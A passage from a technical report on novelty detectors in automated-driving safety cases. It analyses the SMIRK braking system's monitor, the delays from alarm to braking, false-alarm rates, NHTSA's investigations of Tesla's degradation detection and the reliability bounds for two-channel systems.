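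| Road obstacles, camera | Semantic, some covariate | Maximised entropy | Best pixel F1 on test labels | 35% of objects | 2021, Chan and colleagues |
| Road obstacles, camera | Semantic, some covariate | LR | Benchmark default or the entrant's own | At most 36% of objects; 22% if misses equal false detections | 2025, Shoeb and colleagues |
| Road obstacles, camera | Semantic, some covariate | SAFe | Catch 95% of test anomalies | 5% of pixels by construction; flags 0.04% of normal pixels | 2026, Delić and colleagues |
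| Road obstacles in ISSU, camera | Semantic and covariate | UNO, trained on Cityscapes | Catch 95% of test anomalies | 5% of pixels by construction; flags 90.8% of normal pixels | 2026, Delić and colleagues |
| Unfamiliar objects, lidar | Semantic and covariate | LIDO | Catch 95% of test anomalies | 5% of points by construction; flags 32.7% of normal points | 2026, Yan and colleagues |
| Wrong pixels, known classes | Mostly covariate | DINOv2, linear output | Accept 95% of correct test pixels | 38.8% of wrong pixels | 2024, Vu and colleagues |
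| Wrong pixels, known classes | Mostly covariate | DINOv2, Mask2Former output | Accept 95% of correct test pixels | 63.6% of wrong pixels | 2024, Vu and colleagues |
| Wrong car boxes, lidar | Covariate (rain) | Ensemble of four | At most 10% of accepted boxes wrong, set in another condition | 17% of accepted boxes wrong | 2026, Patel and Jung |

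## A published safety case with a novelty detector: SMIRK

Most of the miss rates measured on road data come from detectors tested on their own. SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in an industrial driving simulator, is a rare public example of a system with a novelty detector and a complete safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the system's requirements, test results and full safety argument. The paper follows York's AMLAS guidance and adapts many of the requirements from the pedestrian-crossing study by Gauerhof and colleagues.

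SMIRK's ODD covers only driving on a country road between green fields, on a clear day, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The simulator's catalogue supplied eight human figures and five simple shapes: a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder. The shapes represent everything that is not a person.

### Which way the flag acts

SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

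1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision. If this is under 4 seconds, the next step begins.
2. A small YOLOv5 detector looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks the contents of the box. SMIRK rejects the detection if the reconstruction error is above 0.004.
4. A set of rules checks that the detection is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
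5. If the detection passes, SMIRK brakes at full power.

A flag from the autoencoder therefore cancels the braking. Goal G3 in the crossing example is based on the opposite assumption, that a flag makes the car more cautious.

| Object ahead | Detector | Monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Finds a pedestrian | Accepts | SMIRK brakes correctly |
| Pedestrian | Finds a pedestrian | Rejects | Missed pedestrian, caused by the monitor |
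| Pedestrian | Finds nothing | Does not run | Missed pedestrian |
| Shape | Finds a pedestrian | Accepts | Ghost braking |
| Shape | Finds a pedestrian | Rejects | The monitor prevents ghost braking |

The monitor can prevent "ghost braking", which is emergency braking when no pedestrian is in the way. It cannot prevent a missed pedestrian, because it runs only after the detector has found someone, and it can cause a miss by rejecting a correct detection. Which hazard a monitor reduces depends on whether a flag prevents braking or triggers it, so a safety case needs more than the statement that "the monitor rejects unfamiliar inputs". To reduce missed pedestrians, a monitor would have to examine objects that the radar reports but the detector does not recognise, and a flag would have to trigger braking.

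Borg and colleagues based their choice on their hazard analysis. It rated a missed pedestrian as more severe than ghost braking but also as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. It rated ghost braking as almost uncontrollable. This reasoning depends on an attentive driver. SMIRK also has no driver interface, so the driver gets no warning when the system detects a person and then rejects the detection.

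It is easy to misstate which errors the safety cage reduces, even in a published paper. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), which describes SMIRK while it was still under development, says the cage mitigates false negatives, which are missed pedestrians. In the finished system, the cage mitigates false positives instead.

### The threshold and the 10-metre limit

Borg and colleagues divided the figures and shapes among three datasets, so that no figure or shape appears in more than one.

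| Dataset | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business man, business casual woman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casual woman, business casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Business woman, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

They trained the autoencoder on part of the development data and used the rest to choose the threshold. At the chosen value of 0.004, the autoencoder rejects roughly as many samples from the rest as there are outliers in it. This rule compares only the two totals, so the rejected samples need not be the outliers. With 100 cylinders in the data, a threshold that rejected 80 cylinders and 20 pedestrians would satisfy it. The rule also isn't based on a tolerable rate of ghost braking or of missed pedestrians.

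At close range, the autoencoder could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people, which Borg and colleagues attribute to a shortage of close-up training images. They compared its reconstruction errors for objects at all distances and for those beyond 10, 20 and 30 metres. Beyond 30 metres, the errors separated cylinders from people well, but a 30-metre limit would have left the monitor switched off for much of an approach, so they chose 10 metres. Closer than that, SMIRK skips the autoencoder, so a shape that the detector mistakes for a pedestrian can reach the braking decision unless the rules stop it.

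They also changed the autoencoder's input. At first it received the whole camera image and showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not pick out the shapes because the background dominated the reconstruction error. The final version receives only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. This made it better at rejecting objects but removed the whole-scene check that might have detected when the car left its ODD.

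### Results on the verification data

Engineers who had taken no part in developing the model ran the verification tests, on 208,884 images.

| Verification data | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False positives within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) |

(One of the paper's tables also gives 2,972 misses for the 50-metre range. But correct detections there fell by 2,762, from 86,847 to 84,085, so misses must have risen from 165 to 2,927, which is the figure in another of its tables.)

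The safety case depends on the monitor to meet one of its requirements, which limits false positives within 80 metres to 0.1% of images. The detector alone had a rate of 0.21%, and adding the monitor reduced it to 0.015%.

This improvement came from rejecting shapes that the detector had mistaken for pedestrians. By subtraction from the paper's counts for separate groups of images, about 306 of the 330 false positives were shapes, out of some 708 images of shapes within 80 metres. The detector therefore mistook a cube or pyramid for a person in about 43% of those images, although its training data had included cylinders as examples of things to ignore. The autoencoder rejected all of these false positives. The 23 that remain are boxes around real pedestrians, for whom SMIRK would be right to brake, but they overlap too little with the true boxes to count as correct.

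The monitor also rejected 2,762 correct detections (1.8%), nine for every false positive it removed. That ratio reflects the test set, where pedestrians outnumber shapes by more than 200 to 1. If a missed pedestrian and a ghost braking are equally bad, and each frame is counted separately, the monitor does more good than harm when at least 4% of the objects on a collision course are shapes. If a missed pedestrian is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 30%. Developers would therefore need to know how often their cars meet such objects, relative to pedestrians, to tell whether this monitor makes the cars safer.

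### The construction worker

Over all distances, the monitor raised the number of misses from 54 to 2,600 among men, but only from 4,126 to 4,329 among children and from 74 to 87 among women. The only man among the three figures in the verification data is the construction worker. The development data contained two men, one in casual and one in business clothes. The difference therefore probably reflects clothing rather than sex. Most likely, the autoencoder reconstructed the worker's clothes badly because it had not been trained on anything like them.

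If so, the monitor worked as a novelty detector should, flagging the worker because he was unlike the training data. But the pedestrian detector had recognised him correctly, and the flag turned that detection into a miss. A braking system on a country road can also be expected to encounter road workers. AAA, the American motoring organisation, says high-visibility clothing may still be difficult for the pedestrian braking systems in production cars, though those systems may fail for other reasons.

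The internal test did not reveal this problem. In that test, the monitor cut false positives within 80 metres from 444 to 13 and added only 20 misses, because both pedestrian figures wore clothes much like those in the development data.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, including a limit of 7% on misses within 50 metres. The pooled miss rate of 3.2% is within that limit, but the rate for the construction worker alone is probably above it. All the misses that the monitor added were within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the worker. Each pedestrian figure went through the same 616 scenarios, and the child's produced 30,731 images within 50 metres. If the worker's produced about as many, SMIRK missed him in at least 8.3% of them. SMIRK is also required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. The project's log of erroneous behaviour covers partly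 hidden pedestrians and distant children, but not the worker.

It is also unclear whether the component meets a requirement on consecutive frames. As worded, the requirement allows at most 1% of five-frame sequences to contain two or more frames with a missed pedestrian, but the results table allows up to 3%. The detector alone had 0.13%, which meets both limits. With the monitor, the figure was 2.3%, which meets only the looser one.

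Once SMIRK's monitor rejects an object, that object stays rejected, so later frames cannot correct a wrong rejection. Borg and colleagues justify this policy on the grounds that the ODD allows only one object in each scenario. The policy stops a rejected shape from being accepted on a later frame, but one bad reconstruction can also prevent SMIRK from braking for a real person at all.

This did not happen in the simulated drives. SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, four of which used the construction worker. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios, where the person started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. In the 13 scenarios with shapes, it never braked for one. Repeats with small random changes to speeds and distances also passed. These drives are better evidence than single images because they test the whole system, but there were few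 of them. If SMIRK had an 8.3% chance of rejecting the worker on each drive, it would still complete eight drives without a rejection about half the time.

### The monitor in the safety argument

The monitor supports three goals in SMIRK's GSN diagrams. One is that the component rejects input unlike its training data, to avoid ghost braking. The solution cited for this goal is the safety cage architecture, which is a design rather than a measurement. The test results appear in a separate part of the argument, under the goal that the model meets its safety requirements on the verification data.

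The other two goals are that, in operation, the design adequately monitors for erroneous inputs and outputs and responds acceptably to them. SMIRK responds by leaving the driver in control and not braking. The monitoring goal covers more than the autoencoder does, because a missed pedestrian is also an erroneous output, and the autoencoder does not run when the detector finds nothing.

The evidence for the first goal is good, but only for spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids in one simulated landscape, at distances of 10 metres or more. The developers listed all five unfamiliar objects that SMIRK had to handle, kept these four out of the development data, and found that the system rejected all four.

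Rejecting all four shapes gives little support to a claim about unknown inputs. The shapes are not a random sample of everything a car might mistake for a person. Borg and colleagues name animals and traffic cones as possible causes of ghost braking, and a deer or a roadside statue has far more in common with a pedestrian than a cube does. Even if the sample were random, a monitor that failed to reject 53% of kinds of object would still have a 5% chance of rejecting all four.

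### Limitations and later work

Borg and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that simulated data particularly limits the value of the negative examples, because scenes contain only what a script puts there and vary little except in their clouds. All the shapes share one simplified radar signature, and more realistic signatures might have changed the system tests. They have not systematically analysed how the argument would carry over to a real vehicle. They also accept that the work's validity is weaker because the project largely removed the record of who contributed what, which it did because their industrial partners were wary of liability.

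RISE, the Swedish research institute responsible for SMIRK, tells users never to run it in a real vehicle. The safety case covers only the machine-learned part and assumes that the rest of the development complies with ISO 26262.

Other researchers can build on SMIRK's material. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* presents the original images alongside a later collection, and *PCICF* (2025), a framework for classifying pedestrian crossings, cites the SMIRK papers. A successor project, SMILE IV, set out to apply the safety architecture to two kinds of small autonomous vehicle. According to Halmstad University's *SMILE IV* page, the project runs from September 2023 to November 2026 and its partners include Volvo Group. SMIRK's response to a flag would no longer be justified in a vehicle without a driver, because nobody would be there to brake for a person whose detection the monitor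 had rejected.

Henriksson, who designed SMIRK's outlier detector, concluded from this and his other studies in 2023 that methods which work on small images do not always transfer to realistic driving tasks. He also found that they often need a lot of tuning, which developers must repeat for each new version of the perception network. SMIRK's autoencoder is a separate network, but it examines the boxes that the pedestrian detector draws, so retraining that detector would change the autoencoder's input. The developers would then have to recheck the 0.004 threshold and the 10-metre limit, preferably on test data with more than one construction worker.

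## From alarm to safe reaction

In SMIRK, a flag cancels braking. In most other proposals, including goal G3 in the crossing example, a flag is assumed to make the car more cautious. Whether the added caution helps depends on how much road is left when the car reacts and how often it reacts for no reason, but benchmarks don't measure either.

### From a score to the brakes

A flag passes through several stages before the car slows down:

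1. The monitor computes a score for the current frame.
2. The software compares the score with a threshold that the developers fixed before the car went into service.
3. A filter waits until enough recent frames have crossed the threshold, for example three in a row, so that one odd frame does not trigger a reaction.
4. The planner chooses a reaction, such as slowing down, braking hard, stopping or asking a driver to take over.
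5. The brakes, or the driver, carry it out.

The car keeps moving throughout. If it travels at speed v, takes t seconds to begin braking and then slows at a constant rate a, it needs a distance of

d = vt + v² / (2a)

In the crossing example, the car is 50 metres from the crossing when its camera records the first suspicious frame. It is travelling at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, and the camera takes ten frames a second. The times below are illustrative.

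| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and monitor process the first suspicious frame | 0.2 s | 3.3 m |
| Filter waits for two more suspicious frames | 0.2 s | 3.3 m |
| Planner chooses a reaction | 0.1 s | 1.7 m |
| Brakes reach full force | 0.2 s | 3.3 m |
| **Total before full braking** | **0.7 s** | **11.7 m** |

Hard braking at 6 m/s² takes another 23 metres, so the car stops 15 metres before the crossing. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 46 metres, so the car stops 8 metres past the crossing. With hard braking, the longest delay that still lets the car stop in time is 1.6 seconds. The five-member ensemble that Heidrich and colleagues timed at 2.11 seconds would exceed that limit on its own.

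Handing over to a driver takes longer. If the driver needs two seconds to understand the alert and press the pedal, full braking begins after 2.7 seconds, 5 metres from the crossing, and the car reaches it at about 53 km/h.

Braking distance grows with the square of speed. With the same delay and hard braking, a car at 120 km/h needs 116 metres to stop instead of 35. The monitor would then have to flag an obstacle while the obstacle still covers very few pixels, and missed small objects affect pixel-level benchmark scores the least.

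### False alarms at ten frames a second

At ten frames a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of familiar frames produces a false alarm every two seconds on average. Many benchmark results are worse than 5%.

Nearly all of the monitor's alarms are false, because novel frames are rare. Suppose that one frame in 10,000 is novel, and that the monitor flags 95% of novel frames and 5% of familiar ones. In 10,000 frames, or about 17 minutes of driving at 10 frames per second, it raises about 500 false alarms and on average 0.95 correct ones, so only about one alarm in 527 is correct.

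Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more novel frames. How many more depends on how much the scores of familiar and novel frames overlap. The table assumes that both sets of scores have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, far enough apart to give the 5% and 95% above. Such a detector has an AUROC of 0.99, which is very good by benchmark standards.

| Familiar frames flagged | Average time between false alarms | Novel frames flagged | Share of flags that are right |
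|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 seconds | 95% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10 seconds | 83% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 100 seconds | 58% | 5% |
| 0.003% | 1 hour | 23% | 45% |

One false alarm an hour is still a lot if each one makes the car brake hard, and at that setting the monitor misses more than three-quarters of the novel frames.

Filtering over several frames removes fewer false alarms than it would if the monitor's errors were independent from frame to frame. With independent errors, three false flags in a row would occur with a probability of 0.05³, or about once every 13 minutes, while the monitor would still flag 86% of novel runs of three frames. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so a patch of wet road that triggers a false flag in one frame will probably trigger one in the next.

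If each run lasts two seconds, the 5% of wrongly flagged frames amount to one false episode every 40 seconds, and a three-frame filter removes none of them. If each novel object also stays in view for two seconds, one novel frame in 10,000 means one novel object every five and a half hours. The car would then have 500 false episodes for each real one, which is about as bad a ratio as before. Developers can find out how much a filter helps only by testing it on continuous drives, but much of the benchmark data consists of separate images.

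### Choosing a reaction

At the loosest threshold in the table, the monitor raises 526 false flags for each correct one. Braking hard at every flag would therefore be worthwhile only if failing to react to a novel frame were more than 526 times as bad as braking unnecessarily. It could be, since a collision can kill someone, but most novel frames would not lead to a collision even if the car didn't react. If one in a hundred would, a collision would have to be more than 52,600 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. Braking at every flag would also stop the car every two seconds, making it unusable whatever the ratio.

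A low threshold is more practical when the reaction is mild. Slowing from 60 to 50 km/h does little harm when the alarm is false, and it shortens the total stopping distance in the example from 35 metres to 26. Developers could set two thresholds, so that the car slows a little at a moderate score and brakes hard only at a high one. The mild reaction still has to be rare enough that the car makes progress and the drivers behind it can predict what it will do.

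A complete stop on a fast road exposes the car to the traffic behind, even though it looks like the most cautious reaction. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, reports a fatal rear-end crash in Mesa, Arizona, involving a Model 3 that was stationary on a freeway with its driver assistance engaged. A few weeks earlier, another Tesla driver had died in a similar crash in a live lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. State troopers could not say why that car had stopped, according to Lambert's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* (2026). There is no evidence that a monitor ordered either stop, but a car stopped by a monitor would be exposed to the same danger.

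Pulling over first is often better, but it requires perception to work well enough to find a clear path to the roadside, and an alarm puts that in doubt. Pulling over can also make a crash worse, as it did in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver's car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then part of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over, so it drove on and dragged her about six metres. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars the following month. No novelty detector was involved, but any fallback that relies on the car's own classification of what has just happened could fail in a similar way.

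### Measuring the effect on the whole vehicle

Whether a flag makes the car safer depends on how the car reacts to it, so testing the monitor alone is not enough. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore define three measures for the vehicle as a whole. They give every moment of a drive a safety reward, which drops sharply in a collision, and a mission reward, which reflects progress. Adding up the rewards from a given moment to the end of the drive gives a safety return S and a mission return M.

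- Safety gain is the average of S(with monitor) − S(without monitor).
- Residual hazard is the average of S(with perfect perception) − S(with monitor).
- Availability cost is the average of M(without monitor) − M(with monitor).

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard that perception errors cause in the unmonitored car. A monitor with a safety gain of 0.02 and a residual hazard of 0.08 removes a fifth of that hazard.

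To use these measures, developers have to state what they assume about the reaction. Guerin and colleagues demonstrated this in the CARLA simulator, with a car that brakes when a YOLOv5 detector finds a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. In every run, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The researchers damaged the camera images in twelve ways, including smoke, sun flare, rain and missing blocks of pixels, for a total of 53 runs.

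Their monitor makes two simple checks and stops the car if either raises a flag. The first flags images with too little contrast, which may indicate fog or a blurred lens. The second flags bounding boxes that appear suddenly in front of the car, which may be ghost detections.

They scored the same monitor in two ways. The first counts a frame as hazardous if the detector makes an error and the monitor raises no alarm. The second counts collisions and measures time spent driving.

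| Scored on | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good on the first scoring. The detector made an error in about 25% of frames, and the monitor flagged three-quarters of those while wrongly flagging about 9% of the others. Its results look poor on the second scoring. Without the monitor, 15% of the runs (about eight) ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of these accidents but cut the car's driving time by 80%.

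Availability fell so far because one flag ends a run. Each run lasts up to 220 frames, so a monitor that wrongly flags even a few per cent of them will probably stop the car early. A real car could start again after a false alarm, which would reduce the loss of availability. Most of the runs also had damaged images, which a car would normally encounter far less often. The measured safety gain, however, is probably too high, because the simulated car stops from one frame to the next. A real car needs distance to brake, and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars leaves very little.

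A false alarm can also reduce safety directly. Guerin and colleagues show this with a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. A segmentation network proposes landing areas, and a monitor re-examines each one at a higher resolution and rejects any that seem to contain road or buildings. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on whether it rejects unsafe areas, but only about a third when scored on where the drone actually lands. When the monitor rejects every area, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, which may be above a road. In some images, the monitor therefore made the outcome worse than having no monitor. A car is in a similar situation if a false alarm makes it abandon a safe path and its only fallback is an emergency stop.

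### Giving a driving agent perfect uncertainty information

A planner can also adjust to uncertainty continuously instead of waiting for an alarm, as McAllister and colleagues proposed in 2017. Grabowsky and colleagues tested whether information about uncertainty helps a simulated driving agent that learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent, which can only accelerate or brake, has to drive 150 metres in a straight line as fast as possible without a collision. Two cars ahead of it brake periodically. The agent receives a coarse overhead map of the road, and the researchers deleted cars from this map to imitate perception errors.

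They trained three agents:

- One trained with correct maps. It finished 85% of its validation runs on correct maps, but always crashed when the nearest car ahead was missing from the map.
- Another trained with cars missing some of the time and no indication of when. It drove defensively, with more braking and longer gaps, and finished about 70% of runs on correct maps. When the nearest car ahead was missing, it either crashed or waited until its time ran out.
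- The third also trained with missing cars, but received a code for which cars were missing. It braked less than the defensive agent and generally followed the car ahead more closely. It closed the gap when the code indicated a correct map and widened it when a car ahead was missing.

The information clearly changed how the agent drove, but the evidence that it made the agent safer is much weaker. In test runs where the errors changed along the way, the third agent finished only 20 of 60 runs (33%) and travelled slightly less far on average than the defensive agent. It also reacted with a lag, widening the gap only slowly after a car ahead disappeared from the map. In the timing example, a lag like this would add to the 0.7 seconds.

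These results came from an agent with ideal information. The code was always correct, arrived immediately and identified which cars were missing, whereas a real monitor gives a noisy score and doesn't list the objects that perception has missed. A better-trained agent, or a planner with hand-written rules for following distance, might use the information better. But developers can't assume in a safety case that a planner will react sensibly to an uncertainty estimate just because the estimate is good, so they have to test the two together.

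### Tesla's degradation detection

The most detailed field case concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

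The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 of this system in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA closed that stage on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then the investigation covered nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

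These are silent failures in familiar conditions. Developers know about sun glare and fog, so the monitor's task was much easier to specify than the one in G3, which requires it to recognise inputs that nobody foresaw.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to the agency on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. It would probably not have changed the other six.

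NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, the same day it closed the preliminary evaluation. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more recent incidents. The agency is concerned about the updated version of the system as well as the original. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the agency typically completes such an analysis within 18 months, then closes the case or pushes for a recall.

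In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests, many of which ask for the evidence that a safety case for such a monitor would need. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) divides the delay before a reaction much as the timing table above does. For each condition in which FSD hands control to the driver, Tesla has to state the time

- from when the obscurity first comes into view to when the system recognises it,
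- from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage,
- from first detection to the driver's alert, and
- from the alert to disengagement.

Tesla must also describe any braking or steering at that point and list the conditions that the system cannot recognise. For each crash, it must give the time between the last visibility alert and the impact.

NHTSA also asks for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert, and for counts of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the software. It asks about changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they led to more missed detections, which is the trade-off shown in the threshold table.

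In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. This makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver may take longer to notice the alert, and at 60 km/h the car travels about 17 metres each second. The agency has asked Tesla for its reasons, which are not public, and for any studies of the effect on drivers.

The original deadline was 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended it to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on crash data, driver alerts and changes to reduce false braking. The August deadline still applied to the requests for the time intervals and the error counts. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public version of Tesla's answers, no recall and no closing decision. The answers may never become public in full, since Tesla requested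 confidentiality for an entire response at the earlier stage, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

The case has limits as evidence. Tesla has not published how its monitor works, so outsiders cannot tell whether it resembles the techniques described earlier. NHTSA has not determined that a defect exists. A miss rate cannot be calculated from the nine crashes, because an investigation of crashes leaves out the times the monitor warned the driver soon enough. The number of crashes may also be higher, since NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. The crashes do show that a monitor in mass production can miss ordinary bad visibility, or recognise it too late for the driver to act.

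### Blocked cameras and false braking

The same kind of failure matters less at walking pace. Tesla's "Actually Smart Summon" feature lets owners move an empty car around a car park with a phone. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* describes two incidents in which snow covered the forward cameras and the car clipped parked vehicles. Tesla released six software updates to detect blocked cameras better, and others that reduced missed blockages in wet and snowy conditions. The US regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in April 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), NHTSA had reports of about 100 crashes among nearly 2.6 million vehicles, with no injuries. A weak monitor can be acceptable in a slow car, although the owner was also supposed to be watching.

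Complaints about "phantom braking" show the opposite error. Drivers of 2021 and 2022 Teslas reported that the car slowed sharply on fast roads with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 vehicles. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. The agency found no collisions and closed the case in June 2026 because of the low demonstrated hazard, but noted that the closure is not a finding that no defect exists. Some of the braking in Tesla's data coincided with the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The agency does not attribute the braking to the degradation monitor, so the case is evidence about false reactions in general.

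Tesla released updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. It is unknown whether those updates made the cars miss more real hazards. Developers are under pressure to make the cars less sensitive, because drivers notice and report a car that brakes for nothing, while a missed alarm usually goes unnoticed unless there is a crash. A fleet operator who adjusts the alarm threshold mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to raise it.

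The low hazard of phantom braking also depended on the driver. Most drivers who complained had pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not come to a complete stop. A robotaxi has no driver to do this, so the same false alarm could leave the car stopped in a motorway lane.

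## How much confidence a monitor adds to the safety case

Even a well-designed reaction reduces risk only when the monitor raises a flag. The safety case therefore depends on how often perception fails without one:

P(silent failure) = P(wrong) × P(no flag in time | wrong)

A monitor's miss rate usually comes from a test on unfamiliar objects, but the safety case needs its miss rate on perception's actual errors. Suppose perception makes a safety-relevant error on 1% of occasions and the monitor missed 5% of the unfamiliar objects in its test. If the two kinds of failure are independent, silent failures, which are perception errors the monitor misses, happen on 0.05% of occasions, or one in 2,000, and the monitor cuts the risk by 95%. If the monitor instead misses 40% of perception's actual errors, silent failures happen on 0.4% of occasions, or one in 250, and the monitor cuts the risk by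 only 60%.

The higher figure is realistic. In the BRAVO challenge, the winning network's confidence threshold let through 38.8% of its wrong pixels.

### Why the two failures tend to coincide

Software engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write two versions of the same program to guard against programming faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reviews the experiments, which repeatedly showed that separately written versions do not fail independently. So if each version fails on one demand in 1,000, it does not follow that both fail together on only one in a million.

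The explanation is that some demands are harder than others. When one version fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too. If θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that versions A and B fail on a particular demand, then across all demands

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the average failure rates, and the covariance is positive when the same demands are hard for both. The illustrative figures below apply this to a perception model and its monitor. The monitor is "blind" on a frame if it would not flag an error there.

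| Frames | Share of all frames | Perception wrong | Monitor blind | Share of all frames with a silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2% | 40% | 50% | 0.40% |
| Other | 98% | 0.2% | 4% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 0.41% |

Within each of the first two rows, the two components fail independently. Their overall joint failure rate is still about eight times the 0.05% found by multiplying their average failure rates, because both do badly on the same 2% of frames.

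Shared training data can make the detector and the monitor fail on the same frames. If the people labelling the images overlooked pedestrians in dark clothing, the detector learns to ignore them, and a novelty monitor trained on the same images learns to treat these scenes as normal. Shared features have a similar effect, since a monitor that uses the detector's features cannot flag a scooter rider whose features match a pedestrian's. A shared sensor is worse, because if low sun hides a pedestrian from the only camera, neither component receives any information about that person.

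Covariance can also be negative, in which case the monitor catches more perception failures than it would if the two failed independently. For example, a fog sensor may work best in the conditions where the camera works worst. But developers can choose such a monitor only for weaknesses they already know about.

### When engineers may multiply

Littlewood and Rushby identify a special case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. Their work grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, which has a primary system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler, hard-wired secondary system. Either can shut down the reactor. Nobody could plausibly claim that the primary system, channel A, had no faults, but the secondary system, channel B, is simple enough that it might have none that would ever cause a failure. Littlewood and Rushby call such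 a channel "possibly perfect".

1. If B is perfect, the combined system never fails when it has to act.
2. If B is imperfect, assume pessimistically that it fails whenever A does.
3. The system's failure probability is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B is imperfect does not depend on which demand arrives, so this probability is p_A × p_B, where p_B is now the probability that B is imperfect.

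Engineers still have to allow for causes that defeat both channels, such as a mistaken safety requirement. If the probability of such a cause is C, the bound is C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for p_A and 1 in 100 for p_B. These values give a bound of about 2 in 100,000, half of it from common causes.

A novelty detector with a measured miss rate does not improve the bound in this theorem, because its developers already know that it is imperfect. That makes p_B equal to 1 and leaves the bound at p_A. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the theory to a channel that is "quasi-perfect", but a detector that misses several per cent of its targets is far from quasi-perfect. It may still be useful, but developers have to measure how many of the perception system's errors it catches.

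A monitor's code can also be flawless while its alarm condition is a poor sign of danger. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled in May 1997. A monitor checked one of the aircraft's data buses for faults by testing whether the data was physically plausible, and it treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, but the monitor diagnosed a faulty bus and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

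Littlewood and Rushby use "fidelity" to mean how well the monitored property matches the event it is supposed to reveal. Fidelity varies from one demand to the next, so engineers have to measure it as a failure rate and cannot include it in a claim of perfection. For example, a programmer could verify that a novelty monitor correctly compares a distance with a threshold, but the distance would still be an unreliable sign that perception is wrong.

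For a system whose monitor can only raise an alarm, they give a similar bound: the rate of undetected failures is at most M + F × P. M is the rate of failures from anything the monitor shares with the main system, such as a sensor. F is the main system's rate of other failures, and P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If perception makes 100 hazardous errors in a million kilometres, and 30 of them happen because the object is not visible to the shared camera, even a perfect monitor would miss those 30 without another source of information.

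### Monitors that use depth, motion or another sensor

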